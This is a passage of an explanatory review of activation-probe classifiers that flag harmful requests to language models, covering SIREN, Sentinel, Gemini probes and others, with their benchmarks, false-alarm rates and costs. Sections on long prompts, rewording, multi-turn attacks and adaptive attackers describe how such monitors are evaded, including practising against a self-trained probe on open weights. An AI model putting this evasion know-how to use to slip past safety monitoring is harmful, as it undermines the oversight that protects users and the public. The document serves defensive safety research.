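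| Cascade | Attacks tried so far, and machines that do not cooperate | About eight times the running time on BERT-Base, and many machines |
| PriPert and other noise | Attacks tried so far | A large loss of answer quality for strong protection |

Secure hardware currently seems the best option for a large model that has to answer in seconds, provided that the user trusts the people who control the building where the hardware is kept. AloePri may suit an organisation that already has the weights and only rents computing power, but it hasn't been tested for long. Shuffling also looked safe until someone found that sorting the numbers could defeat it.

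## Detecting harmful requests from hidden states

A company that runs a model can detect harmful requests by applying a small classifier to the model's hidden states. This takes very little extra computation because the model computes those states anyway, and Google already uses such classifiers in Gemini. They work because hidden states can be used to tell fairly well whether a request is harmful. The evidence that hidden states also contain the harmful answer is much weaker.

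### How an activation classifier works

To build a classifier, the provider collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the model and records the hidden states. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which turns a state h into a probability that the request is harmful:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each number in the state, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. If p exceeds a threshold, the service can refuse the request or pass it to a larger model for a second check.

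Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

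### Recognising harm without holding the answer

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, which the prompt usually supplies. A model that had no information about how to make weapons could still represent that a user was asking for it. A classifier's success at detecting harmful requests is therefore no evidence that the model's hidden states contain harmful instructions.

Liu, He and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of several open models (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026). In Qwen3-4B, the probes could separate harmful and harmless prompts from the first layer onward. The first-layer probe may be responding mostly to vocabulary, and it is very unlikely to be detecting an answer to the prompt.

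The same paper has good evidence that the signal remains in the activations when a model complies. Disguising harmful prompts, for example as role-play, reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that many jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to act on a signal that is still present. They add that these results don't show that the model understands malicious intent or uses the same signal to decide whether to refuse.

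There is less evidence that hidden states store answers. Early decoding of Llama 2 recovered only a first token from the middle layers, and the probes that did recover answers the model had refused to give were suited to numbers and choices between options, not instructions.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Studies often summarise a detector's accuracy with an F1 score. If P is the share of flags that are correct and R is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches, then

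F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, the detector, called SIREN, combines all the layers of a model. It averages each layer's states over the tokens of a text and trains a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It then keeps the numbers with the largest weights and multiplies them by

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The worst layer therefore counts for nothing and the best counts in full. A small neural network makes the final classification.

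Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 score over seven benchmarks ranged from 85.6% to 86.7%. Separate guard models, such as Llama Guard, scored between 70.7% and 83.4% when built on the same four models. In Qwen3-4B, the best single layer, in the middle of the network, scored about 79%, so combining layers helped considerably.

SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, whereas the researchers used the guard models as released. But it also did better on a benchmark of other models' written reasoning, which it had not trained on. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate or a test against people trying to evade detection.

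Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0 and 82.7% on BeaverTails for a classifier that reads the last token's state at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The WildJailbreak score covers only the benchmark's plainly worded prompts, because the researchers left out the jailbreaks. On BeaverTails, about 16% of the flags were wrong, and the classifier missed about 19% of the harmful texts. The best dedicated model in the comparison scored only 89.9% on BeaverTails, so that benchmark is hard for other methods too.

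The 99% accuracy Liu and colleagues report is also a best case. Their detector, Sentinel, combines five to eight layers, chosen because they separate harmful prompts well and respond differently to disguises. The harmful training examples were 1,000 sexual prompts for image generators, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of pleasant scenes at home. Sentinel reached 99% on another set of prompts for image generators.

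Sentinel did far worse on Labelled, a more varied collection that includes tweets and descriptions of harmful behaviour. Its accuracy was about 84% for every model, but the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. They also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful texts, depending on the model. A detector trained on one kind of harm may therefore be almost useless for others.

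### Long prompts and other unfamiliar data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, then tested them on data that differed from the training data. The table compares a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, the probe the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

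| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
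| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks, reworded by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because harmless text outweighed the harmful part. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens in a prompt score −1 each, the average is still about −1. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, so a short harmful passage can trigger it wherever it appears.

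Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, since a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One of the other designs caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training on long prompts is another solution, but it required 22 times the resources. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a related weakness, in which its probes made errors when a high-stakes passage appeared in otherwise ordinary text.

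### Flagging the answer as well as the request

A harmful request stays in the conversation after the model refuses it, so a detector may flag the refusal too. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by labelling each part of a conversation separately. They built a detector for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. The detector reads one layer at every token and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so its score can rise at the request, fall during a refusal, and rise again if the model starts to help.

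The detector's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations used for calibration. On new conversations, the detector caught 93.1% of the harmful parts and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text instead of the activations, caught 72.7% with a similar false-alarm rate. At a stricter setting with about 1% false alarms, the activation detector caught 65%.

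The detector still had trouble separating harmful text from the harmless text around it. It flagged 21% of the harmless parts of conversations that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8% of the parts of entirely harmless conversations. Some of these flags may have been correct, because many of the supposedly harmless parts appeared harmful when the researchers inspected them. The detector also raised fewer false alarms in ordinary use than the 5% setting suggests, flagging only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

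The detector reads hidden states from tokens the model has already written, when the answer is at least partly in the text. Detecting harmful help this way therefore doesn't show that the whole answer was present in the activations beforehand.

### People who try to avoid detection

Liu and colleagues gave simulated attackers full knowledge of the team's detector and access to the model's weights. The attackers always evaded a version that read a single layer, but evaded one that read several layers at most 58% of the time. That 58% is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim of more than 94% accuracy under attack. The attackers searched only for prompts that lowered the detector's score, so some of the prompts that got through may no longer have produced a harmful answer.

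An attacker with only a chat window can't run that search, but can try different wordings and see which ones the service blocks. Khatri and colleagues argue that such an attacker can't easily counter a detector whose inputs are hidden. They didn't test this, and the results from Gemini suggest otherwise. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

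Results against recorded attacks look much better. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated system had designed against Beam when it was running without their detector. Adding the detector cut the share of attempts that succeeded and went unflagged from 8.3% to 0.6%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacking system received no feedback from the detector, and a persistent attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

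### Use in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes for a first check and a classifier that takes more compute for a second.

In the Gemini study, a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, since a public service must avoid blocking many legitimate users.

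Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. When set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers against about 7,000 human attempts to obtain information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them.

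The smaller studies also report little overhead, though their measurements aren't directly comparable. Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt, Khatri and colleagues' probe runs in under one millisecond, and SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard model. On Beam, running the detector on its own graphics processor reduced the model's output by 0.6%, while running it on the model's processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

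### Where the defence fits

An activation classifier protects a model only if whoever controls the model chooses to run it. This suits a closed chat service, where users can't see the hidden states or switch off the classifier. But someone who downloads open weights can leave the classifier out. They can also train a similar one on their own copy and practise evading it before trying a public service that runs the same model.

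The provider of a steering service can still run the classifier, which would add a check that doesn't depend on filtering features by name. But customers can steer the activations into states unlike any in the classifier's training data. The provider could run the classifier on a layer before steering begins, which would help identify harmful requests but not harmful answers caused by the steering.

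In split inference, a server could classify the activations it receives from a user's device without turning them back into text. Encryption and secret sharing would prevent this. Secure hardware could allow both privacy and detection if the classifier ran inside the protected area.

Outside auditors may want to check how often a provider's classifier fails. Giving them activations from real conversations would risk exposing users' prompts, because inversion attacks can often reconstruct prompts from activations. The auditors could instead submit their own test prompts and receive only the classifier's scores. To help auditors assess false alarms on real traffic, the provider could share how often the classifier flags conversations, and show them flagged conversations only with the users' permission.
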